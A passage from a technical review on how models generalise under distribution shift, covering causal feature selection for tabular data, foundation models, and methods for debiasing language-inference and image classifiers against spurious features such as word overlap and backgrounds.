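They compared 19 methods and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the familiar and the new domains. They conclude that improving a model on familiar data is likely to improve it on new data too. This fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that extra variables raised both accuracies. However, the correlation covers different tasks as well as different models, and some tasks are easier in every domain. It therefore does not guarantee that the better of two models for one task will stay better after a shift.

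The loss of accuracy correlated with the change in how common each answer is, at about 0.7. For example, if 80% of people in the training data have the answer "no", a model that predicts "no" for everybody is right 80% of the time. In a domain where only 60% have that answer, its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, even though no relation between the variables and the target has changed. Accuracy on familiar data and the change in how common each answer is together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data.

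Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the loss of accuracy and changes in how the variables relate to the target. Causal selection protects against changes in the non-causal relations, so it could help little if most of the loss had other causes. Machlanski and colleagues interpreted the three tasks they examined in the same way. Methods designed for distribution shift did no better. None consistently beat ordinary boosted trees, and they narrowed the gap between domains mainly by lowering accuracy on familiar data.

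### Causes that nobody measured

The theory requires a table with all the causes, and few tables have them. In TableShift's task of predicting which households receive food stamps, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who gets them, but no column records the policy. Reddy and colleagues argue that using more variables helps because of such hidden confounders, which are unmeasured causes of both the inputs and the target.

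A small example shows how. Let $u$ be the hidden condition, with a value of 0 in one training domain and 10 in the other. In each domain, $x$ equals $u$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and the target is

$$y = x - 3u.$$

Within either domain, $y$ rises by 1 for each unit of $x$. But the domain with larger values of $x$ has much smaller values of $y$, so if the domains are equally large, regressing $y$ on $x$ over the combined data gives a slope of about −1.9. The slope has the wrong sign even though the model's only input is a true cause of the target.

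Suppose the table also has a column $z$ that reflects $u$ exactly but has no influence on $y$. Regression on both columns recovers $y = x - 3z$, which holds in any new domain where $z$ still matches $u$. Selecting only causes would discard $z$, the one column that could correct the error. In a simulation with a similar structure, Reddy and colleagues found that adding more columns related to the hidden condition lowered the error.

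They also give a general argument based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For learned features $\phi(X)$, domain $E$ and prediction $\hat Y$, they derive

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi(X);Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X);Y \mid \hat Y).$$

The first term on the right is the information the features contain about the target within each domain, and the second is the part of that information not used in the prediction. On this account, a model should learn relations specific to each domain instead of only those that hold in all of them.

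When the inputs $x$ cause the target $y$, the derivation assumes that $x$ provides at least as much information about the domain once $y$ is known as it did before. This assumption can fail when $y$ is almost a copy of $x$, because $x$ then adds hardly any information about the domain once $y$ is known.

The evidence for hidden confounders in the real tables is also weak. For seven of eight tasks, Reddy and colleagues report that the target and the domain share about 2 units of information once the inputs are known. Those estimates can't be correct, because information about a yes-or-no target cannot exceed 1 bit. Hidden causes are still a plausible explanation, and the small example doesn't depend on the general formula, but these measurements don't show how often hidden causes matter.

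*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, attributes the success of boosted trees partly to their ability to infer stable environments from the data despite hidden confounding.

### Causal information as a guide

A model can also use causal information without discarding the other variables. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds new columns from existing ones, for example by taking logarithms or multiplying two columns. An algorithm first estimates a causal graph and sorts the columns into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and others. Three software agents, trained by trial and error, then choose a group of columns, an operation and, if needed, a second group to combine with the first. The training reward favours columns built from estimated causes, but the agents may use any group.

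The researchers tested CAFE on US census data under three shifts: California to Texas, California to Ohio, and 2014 to 2018. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance on unshifted data. They also tested GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance, and in two of the three shifts the columns it built gave worse results than the raw variables. Building features to fit the training data can therefore make transfer worse, even if it improves the ordinary test score.

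The share of performance that a model keeps doesn't measure its accuracy, since a model that always gives the same answer can keep nearly all of a poor score. The comparison with GRFG is more informative but doesn't isolate the effect of causal guidance. Replacing the causal groups with groups based on correlation lowered the score by 8.0% on a wine-quality dataset and 3.0% on house prices. Those tests used ordinary data, so they don't show how much of the robustness on the census data comes from causal guidance.

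It is also unclear how causal the groups are, because the algorithm assumes linear relations and no hidden confounders, and the discovery algorithms that Nastl and Hardt tried often found no causes. CAFE therefore supports using causal estimates as a mild preference, but not deleting every variable outside the causal set. It also does not test human judgement about causes.

### Tabular foundation models

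Most of these comparisons used models trained from scratch on each table. A tabular foundation model is first trained on many other tables. TabPFN, a classifier used in the lung-scan comparison, was trained on artificial tables generated by random causal models. It takes a new table's labelled rows and an unlabelled row as input, and predicts the missing label without further training.

This kind of pretraining could in principle teach a model which relations are likely to last, but early results under shift were unimpressive. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on nine datasets from TableShift and a similar collection. Across several performance measures, the boosted-tree models CatBoost and XGBoost had average ranks of 2.00 and 2.25, while TabPFN v2 had 4.25, where 1 is best. TabPFN v2 came closer to XGBoost when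 only the mix of inputs changed than when the relation between inputs and target changed. It works best on small tables, so datasets of up to 50,000 rows may have put it at a disadvantage.

Developers have since released several newer versions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates nine models, including TabPFN v3, on three TableShift tasks (loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voting). Each task has a different kind of shift, so a model's weakness on one could come from the task or the shift. A more direct test of causal selection would run these models on the three sets of variables from Nastl and Hardt's study.

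A new hospital or state may not record every variable a model uses, which is a practical reason to use fewer variables, whether or not they are causal. Cheng and colleagues simulated this by removing randomly chosen columns from the test data and filling the gaps with substitute values. With 40% of the columns removed, average accuracy on yes-or-no tasks fell from 84.2% to 62.4% for XGBoost, from 86.9% to 76.4% for CatBoost and from 85.2% to 72.5% for TabPFN v2. A developer who knows which columns will be missing can avoid this by training without them.

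## Does it help to tell the model which features to ignore?

Training a model to discount a named spurious feature can make it rely on that feature much less, though ordinary accuracy usually drops somewhat. It doesn't reliably protect against features nobody named, and it can do harm when the named feature also carries meaning. Most of the evidence comes from text, where developers can't just delete a misleading word as they might delete a column from a table, because the sentence may not make sense without it.

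### Three shortcuts in language inference

The best-known test uses MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task from earlier sections. Each pair is a premise followed by a hypothesis, labelled "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neither". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Among the training pairs with this overlap, the shortcut gives the right label for 2,158 and the wrong label for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a network could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation.

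McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS for three versions of the overlap shortcut, each of which fails on pairs like these:

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
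| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

Templates generated 10,000 pairs for each version, and the hypothesis does follow in half of them. Four networks trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, as in the first row.

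Results on HANS probably overstate the problem for ordinary text. In the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) reports that BERT recognised 12.9% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but 82.5% of those with high word overlap in MultiNLI. Pairs written to defeat a shortcut can also contain unfamiliar grammar, and a network may fail because of the grammar rather than the shortcut.

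### Training on what the bias cannot explain

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, train two models in turn:

1. A bias model receives only the suspect features $I(x)$, such as the overlap between the sentences, and learns to predict the label from them as well as it can.
2. The researchers freeze the bias model and train the main model on the full text. During this training they multiply the two models' probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1:

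$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid I(x))\; p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x).$$

Training adjusts the main model until the combined prediction is right. In use, the main model works alone.

Suppose the bias model gives entailment 80% and the other two labels 10% each, and the main model has learned nothing yet. The usual loss pushes up the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the two models combined give that label. If the pair is an entailment, the push is 0.2, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If the correct label is "neither", the push is 0.9, so the main model learns mostly from pairs that the bias model gets wrong.

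The method works exactly if the biased part of the text, $b$, and the meaningful part, $g$, are independent once the label is known. In that case

$$p(y \mid b, g) \propto p(y \mid b)\; p(g \mid y).$$

The bias model supplies the first factor, which changes from one dataset to another, so the main model only has to learn the second, which stays the same. But if the bias model also learns some of the real meaning, the main model may learn less of it.

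The method also needs exceptions, meaning training examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label. If the bias model predicts every training label perfectly, the main model gets no gradient and learns nothing, so the method could not help on data like Waterbirds-100%. With some exceptions it can work well. He and colleagues wrote the correct label at the start of most hypotheses in the training data, and a random label in the test data. With the correct label on 90% of the training pairs, ordinary networks lost about 20% of their accuracy. Networks trained with a bias model lost about 5% at most, even though the bias model was given the whole hypothesis and not told about the added label.

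### How much did naming the bias help?

He and colleagues compared three bias models on MultiNLI. The most specific used hand-written features, including which words the two sentences share, how similar their vocabularies are, how their lengths differ and whether the hypothesis contains "not". The second used the words of both sentences but ignored their order, and the third used only the hypothesis. The table shows the results with BERT as the main model. The HANS columns give F1 scores for non-entailment, one for each version of the shortcut.

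| Bias model | MultiNLI accuracy | Shared words | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 48.1 |
| Words without order | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Hand-written features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 57.7 |

The hand-written features gave the best average on HANS but lowered the MultiNLI score by 2.8 points. The size of the HANS gain is less certain, because a chart in He's 2022 talk shows the same averages for the three bias models but 36.4 for ordinary training, where the paper reports 6.7. The improvement over ordinary training is 51 points by the paper's figures and 21 by the talk's.

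A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 66.7 on this measure, so the F1 score for entailment is needed to check whether a model has merely switched to giving one answer more often. With hand-written features, that score also rose, from an average of 67.3 to 74.8. With the same features, a cruder method that deletes every training pair the bias model gets right scored about 66 on non-entailment but 10 or less on entailment, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%.

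The success of the hypothesis-only model is more puzzling. It receives only one of the two sentences and cannot detect overlap between them, so part of BERT's improvement must have another source. One possible source is longer training, since BERT trained for 8 passes through the data with a bias model and 4 without. According to the talk, later work found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising after accuracy on MultiNLI has levelled off, and that longer fine-tuning alone outperformed such debiasing methods.

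Two older networks without BERT's pretraining, DA and ESIM, provide better evidence that naming the right feature matters. DA's average HANS score was 5.2 with the hypothesis-only bias model and 40.1 with the hand-written features, while ESIM's scores were 18.7 and 35.8. The hand-written features also lowered their MultiNLI scores more than BERT's, by 13.4 points for DA and 9.2 for ESIM.

Naming a feature did not protect BERT against every test of that feature. One stress test adds an irrelevant phrase containing "not" after the hypothesis. Negation was among the hand-written features, but BERT's F1 score for entailment on this test rose only from 2.4 to 4.3. In a similar test of word overlap, the score fell from 19.2 to 15.0. He and colleagues suggest that the added phrases also disturb the network in other ways.

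### Editing texts so that the label changes

People can also point out the core features and leave the spurious ones unnamed. To make counterfactually augmented data, editors receive a text with its label and change only what is necessary to make a different label correct. The model then trains on both the original and edited texts. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple classifier, trained on the original film reviews, that treated "horror" as one of the most negative words. An editor who makes a negative horror review positive leaves "horror" in place, without needing to know it was a problem, so the word then appears with both labels and predicts neither.

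Kaushik and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model in which the core feature alone determines the target and a common cause $z$ links it to a spurious feature:

$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + \text{noise}.$$

If the model receives $x_1$ exactly, linear regression gives $x_2$ no weight. But a network represents a core feature imperfectly, much like a noisy measurement. If $z$, $u_1$, $u_2$ and the measurement error all have a variance of 1, the weights are 0.6 for the measured $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. As the error grows, they approach 0 and 0.5. Editing changes $x_1$ independently of $z$, which breaks the link between $x_2$ and the target, so $x_2$ gets no weight even when the measurement is noisy.

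Evidence from sentiment classification supports the view that people can find the core features. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 film reviews scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. When random words replaced the passages people had identified, accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. When random words replaced everything else, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp. People may not have to write the edits, however. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), edits generated by a language model gave better results than crowdworkers' edits on most tests with unfamiliar data.

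Results in language inference have been less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited pairs helped no more than a similar number of new ordinary ones. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to edits that change only some of the core features. The talk illustrates this with two reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring", which an editor changes to "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". "Book" and "movie" now appear with both labels, so a simple word-counting classifier gives them no weight, as intended. But it also gives no weight to "good", which now appears with both labels too.

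Joshi and He found the same effect in RoBERTa. They took edits to SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, sorted them by type, and trained the model on one type at a time. The table shows its accuracy on three types of edited pairs.

| Training data (1,400 examples) | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
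| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit made the model better on pairs with that kind of edit and worse on the others. When the researchers mixed more types of edit in a training set of the same size, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Adding more edits without more variety soon stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary SNLI pairs gave better results. The effect of edited data also depended on the network's pretraining. BERT was about as accurate on MultiNLI with edited data as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining, was less accurate with edited data (70.0% against 73.8%).

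The edits even strengthened the known bias linking negation words to contradiction, because adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share labelled "contradiction" rose from 52% in the original pairs to 66% in the edited data. On MultiNLI pairs where a negation word does not signal contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

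Editing probably works better for sentiment than for sentence pairs because a long review contains many opinion words, and the editor has to change most of them. In a short pair, changing one word is often enough, and editors tend to choose the same few changes.

### Spurious features that carry meaning

He distinguishes spurious features that are irrelevant to the answer from those that are necessary but not sufficient. The title "Titanic" may be correlated with good reviews, but a model can ignore it without harm. The word "not" is correlated with contradiction in the training data, but a model that ignored it could not understand the sentence. Word overlap is also necessary but not sufficient, since a model has to compare the words of two sentences to judge how they are related.

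Breaking the correlation is not always enough. In one experiment, RoBERTa trained on high-overlap MultiNLI pairs, selected so that overlap no longer predicted the label. It still did worse on low-overlap pairs, where it had to use word relations that were rare in its training data.

Removing the feature from the network's internal activations can do more damage. One method trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction $v$ that the classifier uses, and repeats. For an activation $h$ and a direction of length 1, each step is

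$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

If the information needed for the task lies along a direction whose cosine with $v$ is 0.8, a single step reduces its strength to 60%. When researchers removed word overlap from a network's activations in this way, they also removed information the network needed for inference.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model restricts the network to features that people have named. Pang Wei Koh, who also led the work on WILDS, proposed this design with other colleagues in 2020. One part of the model, $g$, predicts a list of concepts from the image, such as a bird's wing colour and the shape of its beak. A second part, $f$, predicts the species from those concepts alone:

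$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

This approach lies between hand-designed and learned features, because people choose the quantities but the model learns how to compute them. It requires concept labels for the training images, but it lets a person correct a wrong concept and have the model predict the species again.

Koh and colleagues tested concept models on images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the pairing changed in the test. The concept models made fewer errors than an ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appears on many backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts it well.

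Information about the background can still reach $f$, because $g$ receives the whole picture. Suppose one concept is webbed feet and the feet are out of sight. The model might give webbed feet a probability of 0.6 over water and 0.4 over land. Both are reasonable guesses, but $f$ can now infer the background from a number meant to describe feet. If $f$ and $g$ are trained together, the loss favours passing on this information whenever it helps to predict the species. Rounding each concept to yes or no does not prevent this, since 0.6 becomes "yes" and 0.4 becomes "no". An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse, because the model can separate two species with the same listed concepts in training only by encoding other information in the concept values.

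### Switching off features inside a language model

Recent work looks for named features in networks that have already been trained. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength. People can often guess what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. In a method called SHIFT, from Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the features that influence a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. The person can therefore discover a bias after training, without having suspected it beforehand.

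*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of this procedure on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task is to classify people's professions from text, using training data in which a spurious signal accompanies the profession. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations picks up the bias. A probe trained to detect the spurious signal then ranks the autoencoder's features, and the procedure sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. A second classifier trains on what remains, and comparing the two classifiers' accuracy on unbiased data measures the benefit. No one has to inspect the features, but someone still has to name the spurious signal and label examples of it for the probe.

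The method also assumes that a feature keeps its meaning in new data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. Probes trained directly on the activations did better than the autoencoder's features on familiar datasets, but both varied widely in performance on other datasets. A feature that represents a bias in one collection of texts may therefore miss the same bias in another. The same difficulty arises with the medical shortcuts, such as skin markings, that Janizek and colleagues found in multimodal models, because the effect of those shortcuts changed with the prompt.

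### Biases that nobody named

He and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that its gains depend on knowing the bias in advance. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have the same limit because they rely on group labels, which cover only features that somebody thought to label. Counterfactual editing is less free of this limit than it seems, because the features the model learns depend on the editor's habits.

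Naming the wrong groups can leave a bias completely intact. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example that translates easily into birds. Take two equally large collections of photographs, each with half its pictures over water and half over land:

| Collection | Pictures over water | Pictures over land |
|---|---|---|
| First | All waterbirds | Half waterbirds, half landbirds |
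| Second | Half waterbirds, half landbirds | All landbirds |

The background matches the bird in 75% of the pictures in each collection. If a developer treats the collections as the groups, group DRO can reweight them, but any mixture will still have a 75% match. The developer would have to weight individual kinds of picture to break the correlation.

Stronger pretraining can help even when no one specifies which bias to avoid. He reports that, with ordinary fine-tuning, BERT scored 62.5% on the whole of HANS, a larger BERT 74.1% and a large RoBERTa 77.1%. But none of these models scored above 43% on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

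Describing the task more clearly can also help. Versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to judge sentiment from examples in a prompt where a spurious feature, such as punctuation, always matched the label. They relied heavily on that feature, but they relied on it less when the labels in the prompt were "Positive" and "Negative" instead of 1 and 0.

Pretraining helped the models learn more from a few counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, but they still depended on having those counterexamples in their training data. When researchers removed the MultiNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut, accuracy on HANS fell much further than when they removed the same number of random pairs.
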